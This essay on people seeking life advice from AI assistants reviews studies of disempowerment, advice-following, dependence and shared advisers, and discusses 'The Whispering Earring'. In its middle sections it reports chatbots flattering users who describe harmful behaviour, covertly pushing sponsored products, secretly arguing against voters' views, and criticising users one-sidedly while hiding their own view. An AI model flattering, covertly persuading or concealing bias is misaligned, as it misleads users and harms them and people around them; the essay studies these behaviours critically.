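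In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term approval may be a bad guide to their long-term interests. They also say the approval may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which would be harder to call a fault in the AI.

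In the same sample, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or only the kind of user who gives thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback changed.

### How people fare when they follow the advice

Chat transcripts don't show whether people act on the advice they get, so finding out requires a follow-up. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, and the rate was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

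Yet Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with having a casual conversation with the AI. This result supports neither the hope that a chatbot would be a good life coach nor the fear that it would wreck lives. Two weeks is also too soon to judge a career change. Much of the advice may have been sensible and small, such as going to bed earlier or talking to one's manager, and some people may have planned to do these things anyway. The trial provides much stronger evidence that people act on an AI's personal advice than it does about whether the advice is good.

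Flattering advice may harm people other than the user, which a measure of the user's own well-being would miss. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports on a study led by Myra Cheng in the journal *Science*, in which chatbots tended to side with people who asked about personal matters, even when they described harmful or illegal behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic AI became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Such a person might feel fine two weeks later, and a survey of users alone would not record the effect on a sister still waiting for an apology.

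### Reasons or the bare verdict

Advice would threaten authenticity less if people accepted it only for reasons they endorsed. The experiment by Park and colleagues seems encouraging at first, because the adviser people most wanted to consult used those people's own values to argue for the opposite choice. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For people who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because turning up shows care, while another recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

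An AI that knows how much Dana values her family can argue that she should stay near them, or that she should move away to earn more and support them. Both arguments are reasonable, and whichever one the AI picks will sound like her own reasoning. She can protect herself a little by asking for both. If both convince her, her love for her family doesn't settle the question.

The preference for a dissenting adviser also disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks before they could read the advisers' answers. People may enjoy a contrary view mainly when they can see it and reject it. Those with the most pronounced priorities among their values were the least interested in any of the advisers, answering "none of them" 17% of the time when choosing whom to consult on a new task, compared with 5% for those with the least pronounced priorities.

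In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett tested whether people are persuaded by the reasons in advice. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher. Answers were 13 to 15 points more selfish on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The supposed author made no clear difference to the answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

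In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. The people who got useless answers rated the AI much lower, but its later, normal advice about a dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

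In the third study, each of the 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops are known to become sentient. The recommendation without reasons, which was lengthened by restating the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The figures imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, but the difference between these two shifts could be chance. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option.

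Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. Many of the philosophers discussed earlier object to this kind of deference. But the good reasons in the experiment were rather obvious. Most people already know that an extra $100 would be useful, so reading it gave them little to respond to. A reason they hadn't thought of might have influenced them more. The participants were also judging invented dilemmas in which they had nothing to lose, and Dana would surely think harder about her own father than about a stranger's laptop.

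Even so, a verdict can sway people without telling them anything new, which strengthens the case for asking the AI what one has overlooked before asking it what to do. For the same reason, knowing that a chatbot has a poor record protects people less than they would expect. Someone may remember that it gave terrible advice last week and still drift towards its answer today.

### When a verdict is worth having

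An AI's advice is best compared with whatever help the person would otherwise get. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes people asking Claude about immigration, medication doses, infant care and credit card debt. Most of those questions do have right answers, and someone who can't afford a lawyer or doctor may gain a lot from a good answer. Worrying about their autonomy would be misplaced if the alternative is guessing.

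Many people ask strangers on the internet about questions that have no right answer. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes two studies, with 210 participants, in which experts compared AI answers with the most popular advice on Reddit. They ranked the AI's answers higher overall and on warmth and effectiveness. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a better model doesn't necessarily give advice that experts like more. Like the thumbs-up ratings, these rankings measure how advice reads, not how people's lives went after they received it.

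The people around Dana aren't neutral either. Her mother wants her to stay, and her manager would rather not replace her. The chatbot won't miss her if she leaves, but it hasn't known her for ten years, as an old friend has. That friend might notice that her voice is flat when she talks about the new job, and could tell her that she doesn't sound like herself. This is a better check on authenticity than anything she typed to the chatbot.

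Some people may also have good reason to want a verdict. One participant in the oracle study described asking AI to make decisions during periods of stress and going back to working things out alone when life calmed down. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not in itself disempowering, and someone who knowingly hands over a choice they don't care about loses very little. But handing over a large decision during a period of stress is risky, because the decision is often about the illness or break-up that is causing the stress.

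A recommendation can help even people who don't plan to follow it. Cheng and colleagues describe research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. On this view, oracles have been most useful for the reactions they provoke. Dana could ask the AI which job to take and notice whether the answer disappoints her.

A coin may be better for this purpose, because nobody thinks it knows anything. The AI gives fluent reasons for its answer, and the laptop experiment suggests that even the answer alone could shift her view before she notices her first reaction. If the AI has also guessed which answer she wants, it may give her that one, and she won't feel the disappointment that would have shown her what she wanted. She should at least ask for a one-word answer and write down how she feels before reading any reasons. Even then, she has to interpret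 the feeling. If the answer is "stay" and she is relieved, she may love her life near her parents, or she may just be frightened of starting again somewhere new.

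## Dependence on the provider and on an adviser that many people share

If Dana takes the job, she will have to leave the AI assistant she has used for two years, because her new employer will give her a different one. People depend on an adviser to the extent that leaving it would lose them time or money or make their decisions worse. How often they use it is a poor guide to how dependent they are. Dana uses her assistant every day, but mostly to draft replies, which any rival could be doing for her within days. Tom asks his only once a year, about his taxes, but his past conversations with it are the only record of why he claimed what he did. If he left, he would have to spend several evenings on his taxes and pay an accountant.

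It also matters whether a person is leaving one company's adviser or giving up AI advice altogether:

| Source of dependence | Cost of switching to another AI | Cost of doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Low, since the new AI can do the task | High, until the person relearns it |
| Personal history held by one company | High, unless the person can take it along | High, if there is no other record |
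| Habit | Low | Often high at first |
| Other people's expectations | Low | High, if clients now expect a reply in ten minutes |

When there are many good assistants to choose from, people can switch between them more easily but may find it harder to do without one. Dana's clients won't care which AI she uses, but they will notice if she stops using one and her replies start to take a day.

### What a provider can change

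A company can change an assistant's price, who has access to it, the model behind it and what that model tends to recommend, usually without asking users. Users' main protection is that they can leave, and it weakens as leaving gets more expensive. Suppose leaving would cost Dana $600 and she expects to use the assistant for five more years. Her provider could raise the price by $100 a year, or let the advice become worth $100 a year less to her, and she would still be worse off if she left.

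Advertising shows how quickly terms can change. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for US adults on its two cheapest plans. By October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. People who don't want ads can pay for a higher plan or accept fewer free messages a day. To choose the ads, a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

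OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what could happen if a provider made no such promise. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

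| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

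Arguing for sponsored books had a large effect, while putting them first had little. Labels barely helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The five models in the experiment, from five companies, were about equally persuasive.

However, the stakes were tiny. Most participants preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had chosen, and sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average. People would surely examine a mortgage more carefully, but a bad one would also cost them far more.

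An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. In 40 simulated shopping cases in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, the AI making the final choice picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after questions designed to favour it. No real shoppers took part, but the result is worrying given the earlier finding that people overlook mistakes in the parts of a plan an assistant has asked them about. A simple defence is for users to set the format themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short prompt defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but users benefit only if they suspect steering or make the prompt a habit.

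### Leanings that nobody paid for

A model can favour one side even without a sponsor. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each model to pick a side, then asked it in a fresh conversation to help a user who leaned one way or the other. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% didn't disclose that the model had a view.

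The models also differed greatly. On public policy, Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own side whatever the user thought, three models mostly followed the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict. All six could argue either side well when asked, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training. If Dana's provider switches models, the new one may respond quite differently to her opinions, and she might notice only that it seems more or less agreeable.

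This study measured only what models write. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured whether a chatbot changes what people believe. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Those participants' views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

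One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage the topic. Brief mentions also seem to persuade weakly, since people whose conversations probably gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject changed their views no more than others did.

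These results are reassuring about a company that wants to secretly shift its users' politics, but less so about advice. The voters were protected because the AI had few chances to bring up politics. Someone who asks which job to take or which book to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation, so the book experiment is probably the better guide for such requests.

The voters rated the persuading chatbot as slightly more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company that manipulates its users could lose them to a rival. That risk is smaller with users like Tom, who would have to leave their records behind to switch.

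### Two weeks without AI

Dependence can also grow because people stop turning to each other. In mid-2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned 306 people to 14 days without AI and a control group of 319 to one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and relationships and personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in their conversations.

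Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. This is a small effect, enough to move an average person from about the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). There was no clear effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked, though hours don't measure how much people got done.

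Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. They reported using AI less than the control group, but the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference.

When people in the two-week group were asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of their comments described little or no change, and about the same share described an improvement. In 8%, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. This matters for dependence because the people who could replace an AI adviser are often the ones its users stop calling. If Dana asks the AI everything she used to ask her brother, she saves him some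 trouble, but she may find it awkward to start asking him again.

The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but didn't vary with how much time they spent with AI each day. That fits the distinction between dependence and frequency of use, although long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and they rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. In the two-week group, 86% finished the main survey, compared with 74% of the controls, and the researchers' correction for this difference rests on assumptions about the people who dropped out. About a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group broke the ban at least once, despite an $80 bonus for keeping to it.

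Everyone in the sample had also agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week. This means that they expected to lose roughly $40 at most from a week without it, and that the people who depended on AI most never took part.

Other evidence suggests that a chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on how it is used and by whom. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial of 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet a pilot programme in New York reported less loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot. The results may differ because people who live alone and see few others have less contact to lose.

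### When everyone has the same adviser

If Dana misses the voter registration deadline in her new county, the clerk can probably sort it out, but the clerk can't do that for everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 new residents need to know the date. If each works alone and has an 80% chance of getting it right, about 200 get it wrong. If they all ask the same AI, which gives everyone the same answer and has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

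On average the AI causes 50 mistakes instead of 200, so it does a quarter of the harm if each mistake is equally harmful. But suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of people who are wrong together, because they all need the clerk in the same week. The expected harm is then about 200², or 40,000 units, when people work alone, and 0.05 × 1,000², or 50,000, when they share the AI. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the expected harm from sharing it would fall to 10,000. Sharing a sufficiently accurate adviser can therefore be better even when joint mistakes are especially harmful. A shared mistake may also be easier to spot, and the provider can correct it for everyone at once.

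Some advice goes wrong only because so many people receive it. An AI might correctly tell one person that a certain neighbourhood is cheap, but if it tells 5,000 people, their demand will soon push prices up.

A shared adviser can also narrow the range of ideas people consider. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another. Because their own stories improved, the writers had no reason to stop using the ideas. People may not notice the narrowing, because they still feel they are choosing. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they saw. Something similar could happen if thousands of people in Dana's position asked for their options and all got the same four.

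A widely used adviser is also predictable, and other people can exploit that. Liu and Sinchaisri model an expert who can look up what the AI will tell a client. Asking the AI protects the client less when the expert is sure the client will ask. Suppose an estate agent values Dana's house. If she also asks the AI, she averages the two valuations, and if she doesn't, she accepts the agent's. The AI's figure is $300,000, and the agent wants her to settle on $320,000. If the agent is sure she will ask the AI, the agent can tell her $340,000, and the average will be $320,000. If there is only an even chance that she will ask, the agent's best answer is $324,000, because she might accept a higher figure without averaging it.

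### Knowledge that nobody passes on

People who rely on AI advisers may write down less of the knowledge those advisers learn from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this worry, in which a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can bear (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). People who work such things out for themselves learn both together, and some of the general knowledge reaches everyone else. An AI that answers the personal question directly removes much of the reason to make that effort.

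Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the model to a simple formula. Let G be the stock of general knowledge, from 0 to 1, e the effort people make, λ the amount of shared knowledge each unit of effort adds, and δ the share of the stock that fades each year. Next year's stock is

(1 − δ)·G + λ·e

and the stock settles at λe/δ. If 5% fades each year and people's efforts add 0.04, it settles at 0.8. If AI leads people to halve their effort, it settles at 0.4, though it takes about 14 years to fall halfway there. In the full model, the loss can feed on itself, because the AI's advice is less useful to people who lack the general knowledge to go with it. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

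Nobody has measured how sharply people would cut their effort, so that condition may not hold. The best evidence so far is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its main results on stability.

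Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption is already false in mathematics, where AI finds new results, and it will probably prove false in more fields. The worry is more convincing for knowledge that someone must first get in person. If a removal firm in Dana's new town breaks furniture, an AI can learn this only when a customer reports it somewhere the AI can read.

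The remedies differ a lot in what people would have to give up. The Stone Center summary describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. This would deny people better advice now to prevent a loss that may never come. In the model, pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps. That seems a much better place to start, and Dana could contribute by posting a review of the removal firm.

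### When restraint is costly for one person

Even people convinced by these arguments may feel unable to limit their reliance on AI advice. Forethought suggests that those who rely on it more may be more successful and gain outsized influence. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding.

Suppose Dana and Tom compete for a promotion worth $10,000. Heavy use of AI would cost either of them $2,000 in lost skill and independence. If only one uses it heavily, that person gets the promotion. Otherwise, each has an even chance.

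| | Tom holds back | Tom uses AI heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana holds back** | Each expects $5,000 | Dana $0, Tom $8,000 |
| **Dana uses AI heavily** | Dana $8,000, Tom $0 | Each expects $3,000 |

Dana and Tom each gain $3,000 by using AI heavily, whatever the other does, so both do. They each end up $2,000 worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that applies to both of them might solve it, though good intentions won't. For example, a manager could judge candidates partly on work done without AI.

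The dilemma depends on the prize being fixed. If heavy use also raised the value of each person's work by more than $2,000, and they kept that gain, they would both be better off if they both used it. Much of the benefit of good advice is like this. For example, Dana's correct tax return takes nothing from Tom. Competitive pressure is most worrying where people mainly want to rank above each other, as in promotions, admissions and elections.

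### Would competing advisers solve the problem?

One reply is that most of these risks come from having only a few large providers. If people could choose among many advisers, take their history with them and run some models on their own computers, no company could keep them from leaving. This is largely right about price, access and unwanted changes. A model that Dana runs herself stays the same until she replaces it, and shows ads only if she lets it.

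Moving personal history to a new assistant also seems feasible. Velez and colleagues asked recruits who already used AI for a "handoff document", in which their old assistant described their preferences to the new one. Over the next four weeks, average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. But the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and didn't report a comparison with newcomers who had no document, so the experiment doesn't show how much the document helped.

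Competition does less to prevent bad or biased advice. Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so ten advisers may protect a county much less than ten independent ones would. Owning the model doesn't remove its leanings either, since anyone can download three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested. And if users prefer advisers that flatter them, competition gives companies a reason to provide flattering ones.

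Variety may still help people learn. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that replacing several specialised local systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one question. For example, an adviser trained on one county's rules might be less capable overall but more accurate about that county's registration deadline.

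A shared adviser could also help people cooperate. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if different groups follow different advisers, some will be told that a dangerous race should stop while others carry on. The essay says this could turn a stag hunt, in which everyone is willing to cooperate if the others do, into a prisoner's dilemma. Dana and Tom might find it easier to hold back if they both trusted the same adviser and it recommended this to each of them. That works only if the adviser is honest, and the essay also warns that developers have an incentive to train away advice that is bad for business.

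Finally, competition among advisers does not reduce dependence on AI as a whole. With ten excellent assistants, Dana would have even less reason to phone her brother and would feel more pressure to keep up with Tom.

### Testing one's own dependence

The easiest way for Dana to test how much she depends on her provider is to switch. She can ask her assistant for a handoff document, correct it, and use a rival for a week. She can then ask both assistants the same ten questions. If the rival does badly only on questions about her past, her history is tying her to her provider, and she should download a copy she can read without the assistant. The comparison may also reveal a bias. If one assistant keeps recommending the same bank and the other never mentions it, she should ask each for a table of all the options, with fees.

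Going without any AI for a while is a fuller test. Two weeks is reasonable, since Zhao and colleagues found that differences in social contact grew over that time. She should make an exception for emergencies. Before she starts, she can write down the smallest payment she would accept for doing without AI. Each time she wants to ask it something, she notes the question and what she did instead. At the end, she marks which questions she handled alone, which somebody else helped with, and which went badly or were never dealt with.

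The last group is the best measure of her dependence, and it may be quite different from what she uses the assistant for most. She might miss its drafts forty times and lose only a few hours, but find that she can't explain her pension to her brother. She could keep using the assistant for drafts every day and spend an evening learning how her pension works.

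## Whether to follow an adviser that is always right

Most of the reasons for caution so far apply because an AI can be wrong, put its provider's interests ahead of Dana's, or be unavailable when she needs it. If her adviser had none of these faults, she would need a reason other than the risk of bad advice to make some decisions herself.

The best-known version of this adviser appears in *The Whispering Earring*, a very short story that Scott Alexander (2012) posted on his blog under the title *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. A jewelled earring whispers suggestions to its wearer, each beginning "Better for you if you". Its first suggestion is always to take it off, and if the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. Its later advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, though not always the best possible. It also serves the wearer's own happiness,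 and will recommend doing a job badly and spending the afternoon in bed if that would make them happiest. A book records the lives of 274 wearers, none of whom regretted following the advice, though all who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast, and finally it directs individual muscles with hisses and clicks that the wearer obeys by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away, while the parts that control reflexes have grown. A sage who learns this puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, then takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest treasure vault.

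### Three readings

Most readers see Alexander's parable as a warning against handing over one's agency, even to something that means well. Alexander rejected this reading within days. In a follow-up post, quoted in frontpage, which reproduces a Hacker News discussion of the story, he admitted that the parable "didn't work". He had meant it to be about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself".

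Alexander's idea may be that someone who always saw the best option would have nothing left to decide, whether the knowledge came from an earring or from their own brain. One reader objected that the story can't mean this, because the earring has a mind of its own, and a person who chose equally well by thinking would have a healthy brain. The objection seems right, since few people would pity Dana for having superb judgement. Readers are probably disturbed because the wearers' judgement isn't their own.

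*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, a 2026 essay, offers the third reading, that the wearer may survive inside the earring. The wearer goes on living a coherent life after the part of the brain that supports memory and personality has withered, so the information that made them who they were must be somewhere else, and the earring is the only candidate. If people survive as long as their psychology continues, as the philosopher Derek Parfit roughly held, the wearer has moved to better hardware. On this view, the earring's first suggestion is a fair warning to people who would regard the move as death.

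The author argues that a good enough simulation is the real thing by comparing it to a computer that gives the same output as an abacus for every input. But the earring is useful only because its choices differ from its wearer's. The author replies that stimulants for ADHD lead to better decisions without turning anyone into someone else. That comparison works when the earring gets Dana to bed at the time she had already chosen, but much less well when it decides which job she should take and she only carries out the decision.

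A commenter added that any physical copy of a person would be approximate, and that checking how close it came could take an impossible amount of computation. Another replied that a person could change in small ways and still be the same person. This answers the point about approximation but not the one about checking, which a wearer gets steadily worse at as their brain wastes away. A commenter on the essay's Substack copy, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”*, suggested that wearers might gradually lose consciousness altogether, which their families wouldn't necessarily notice.

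Dana doesn't have to settle any of this, because it matters only at the last stage. When the earring suggests bread for breakfast, her brain is still intact, and she doesn't need a theory of personal identity to consider whether to take the suggestion.

### The advice that every wearer ignored

The earring's first suggestion is to take it off, so someone who resolved to do whatever it said would never hear a second. All 274 people in the book must therefore have disobeyed it at least once, on its most important advice. A reader on Hacker News noticed that they should also have regretted keeping it on, since everyone who disobeys the earring regrets it.

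The earring never again suggests taking it off, so all its later advice is for someone who will keep wearing it. Each piece of advice can be right for that person even if keeping the earring on is a mistake. One of the story's first readers asked whether a person's own judgement would have grown without the earring. Suppose Dana's decisions are worth 60 points each today and would improve steadily to 80 over ten years of practice, while the earring's advice is always worth 70. If she wears it for those ten years, she comes out about even, because her later losses cancel her early gains. But by then her own judgement may have fallen to 20. The earring's advice would be 50 points better than her own decisions instead of 10, so she would have more reason than ever to keep it, although she would have reached 80 without it.

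The advice in this example is always better than what she would have come up with at the time, as it is in the story. Alexander also writes that the earring always tells wearers what will make them happiest. This claim would rule out the example, but it is hard to reconcile with advice that isn't always the best possible.

### Whether a limit would hold

An adviser that is always right would also be right about how much to use it. This is a problem for several of the first readers, who wanted to use the earring in moderation. If Dana sets the limit the earring would recommend, she didn't need to set one, and if she sets a different limit, she will be worse off by the earring's standard.

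Dana's answer depends on what the earring is right about, which in the story is happiness. If she also cares about something else, such as working things out herself, she can reasonably accept a little less happiness to get it, and the earring's record doesn't show that she is making a mistake. An adviser that was right about everything she cares about would take this into account and sometimes give no advice.

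A reader called gjm11 would wear the earring for a day or two each week and obey it on those days. This would preserve most of a person's skill. In the earlier toy model, someone who handles five-sevenths of their decisions alone keeps a skill of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for someone who never gets help. But the rule doesn't limit which decisions a person takes to the earring. Dana could save the job, the house and any marriage proposal for Saturday, when she wears the earring, and make only minor decisions herself on the other six days.

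gjm11 added a second rule: if the earring recommended something without a plausible rationale, they would take it off immediately and leave it off for a month. If one suggestion in 20 had no visible rationale, Dana would get about 20 suggestions before each month's break, which is perhaps one morning's worth once the earring has reached breakfast. An earring that foresaw this would probably stick to advice she could understand, even when something stranger would have been slightly better. She would lose some of its value, but she would never reach the final stage, since nobody can see why they should contract their biceps by 35%. Of all the limits the readers proposed, this one does the most to keep her thinking.

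The policy would be hard to stick to, though. On every day without the earring, she would know that she could make a better decision by putting it on. gjm11 seems to have expected this, and promised to commit to the policy by any available means. But the chess players kept pressing a button they knew was bad for their learning, which suggests that a promise alone wouldn't be enough.

Douglas Scheinberg, another reader, would want to ask the earring only about some things, because always following it would be like playing a video game from a walkthrough. This limit leaves people the problems they enjoy working out. It works less well for hard or unpleasant decisions, because those are the ones people most want help with and may later regret handing over most. It also requires a different earring, since the one in the story gives advice without being asked.

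A third reader, ari_rahikkala, replaced the earring with glasses that make good choices attractive, with a strength adjustable from 0 to 1. Bad career moves would come with annoying voices, and salad would taste amazing. By the formula for combining estimates, an adviser that never errs should get a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.1, Dana would keep nine-tenths of her error. But ari_rahikkala imagined that a low setting might deal with a person's worst temptations first. If a few temptations do most of the harm, a setting of 0.1 could bring much of the benefit.

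The glasses are more troubling than the earring in one respect, because they never make a recommendation that Dana could refuse. She would feel that she was choosing what she liked. She would also judge the dial's setting through the glasses, which ari_rahikkala worried about too. The limit could hold only if she turned the dial to 0 for a while before each decision to change it.

Limiting help may sometimes make it better. In *Links For April 2026* (2026), Alexander relays Josh Lipson's suggestion that therapy works partly because it is limited. An hour a week leaves patients to develop on their own between sessions, while reassurance on demand might prevent that, even if every conversation were just as good. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, an adviser that was always right would limit how much advice it gave.

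### Reasons to decide for oneself

People mostly decide for themselves because it serves some other purpose. Dana does so because she knows about the bridge, needs practice at handling complaints, and might catch a mistake in the contract. An adviser that is always right and always available removes all these reasons, except for the doubt about how much her own judgement would have grown if she had decided for herself.

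Even with an adviser that is always right, people can still want to do some things themselves. One of the first readers of "The Whispering Earring" gave the example of someone who wants to solve a Sudoku by their own reasoning, and a reader on Hacker News imagined doing a crossword while a voice whispers each letter. The person would fill the grid but wouldn't have solved the puzzle, which is what they wanted to do. The earring could still suggest an easier puzzle or going to bed earlier. Another reader thought it would never whisper the letters to someone who wanted to solve the crossword alone. That seems right, so these goals change what a perfect adviser should recommend but don't give anyone a reason to disobey it.

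Much of ordinary life is like the crossword. If Dana apologises to her brother in words the earring chose, he may forgive her, but he hasn't received the apology he thinks he has. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* argues more broadly that commitments to family and friends lose their essential character when an external system fulfils them. This goes too far if it covers all advice. If the earring reminds Dana of her mother's birthday and she phones because she loves her mother, neither woman has lost anything.

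The job offer is different, since few people take a job for the sake of making the decision themselves. But Dana might be equally glad of either choice, because each would shape what she came to value. If so, the earring has no better option to recommend. It could pick one at random or leave the choice to her, and she would be no worse off choosing for herself. So even an adviser that is always right leaves some questions open, and these may include some of the largest.

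Last, deciding may be valuable in itself. Cosmos Institute argues that choosing, struggling and making mistakes are part of a good life as well as a way to get one. Much of its argument concerns the mature judgement that people gain from their mistakes, but this again values deciding as a means, and a perfect adviser would make such judgement less necessary. The remaining claim is that a life Dana directs is better than an equally happy one that something else directs, and arguments probably can't prove this to someone who doesn't feel it.

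People can at least ask what they would give up to decide for themselves. Suppose the earring could choose Dana a husband with whom she would be 1% happier than with the man she would choose herself. Many people would turn that down. Far more would put the earring on if choosing for themselves meant an even chance of a miserable marriage. Hardly anyone would give up anything to choose their own breakfast. This trade-off is behind Raz's condition that on some matters deciding for oneself counts for more than getting the answer right. These examples suggest that deciding for oneself has real but limited value.

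### Whether preferring to decide is a bias

The strongest opposing view is that this preference is just another mistake. Cosmos Institute rejects this view but states it well: people eat and drink too much and pursue things that don't work, so if they are healthier and more satisfied when an algorithm helps them choose, insisting on choosing unaided is "a fetishization of process over results". The 2026 essay similarly suggests that people treat effort and uncertainty as precious only because they have never had perfect advice.

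A participant in *Friday Fun Thread for July 5, 2024* (2024), a discussion on the forum The Motte, went further and doubted that humans like freedom at all. On this view, they like picking from a set of mostly good options that somebody has designed for them, as in a video game, and a perfect device could easily supply that pleasure too. Others replied that a good mentor leaves people able to decide for themselves, and that no mentor controls anyone in as much detail as the earring does.

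The video-game argument shows that the pleasure of choosing is a poor reason to refuse perfect advice, but not that this pleasure is all people want from choosing. If Dana discovered that her adviser had arranged every set of options so that she would pick the one it preferred, she would probably feel cheated, even though she had enjoyed each choice.

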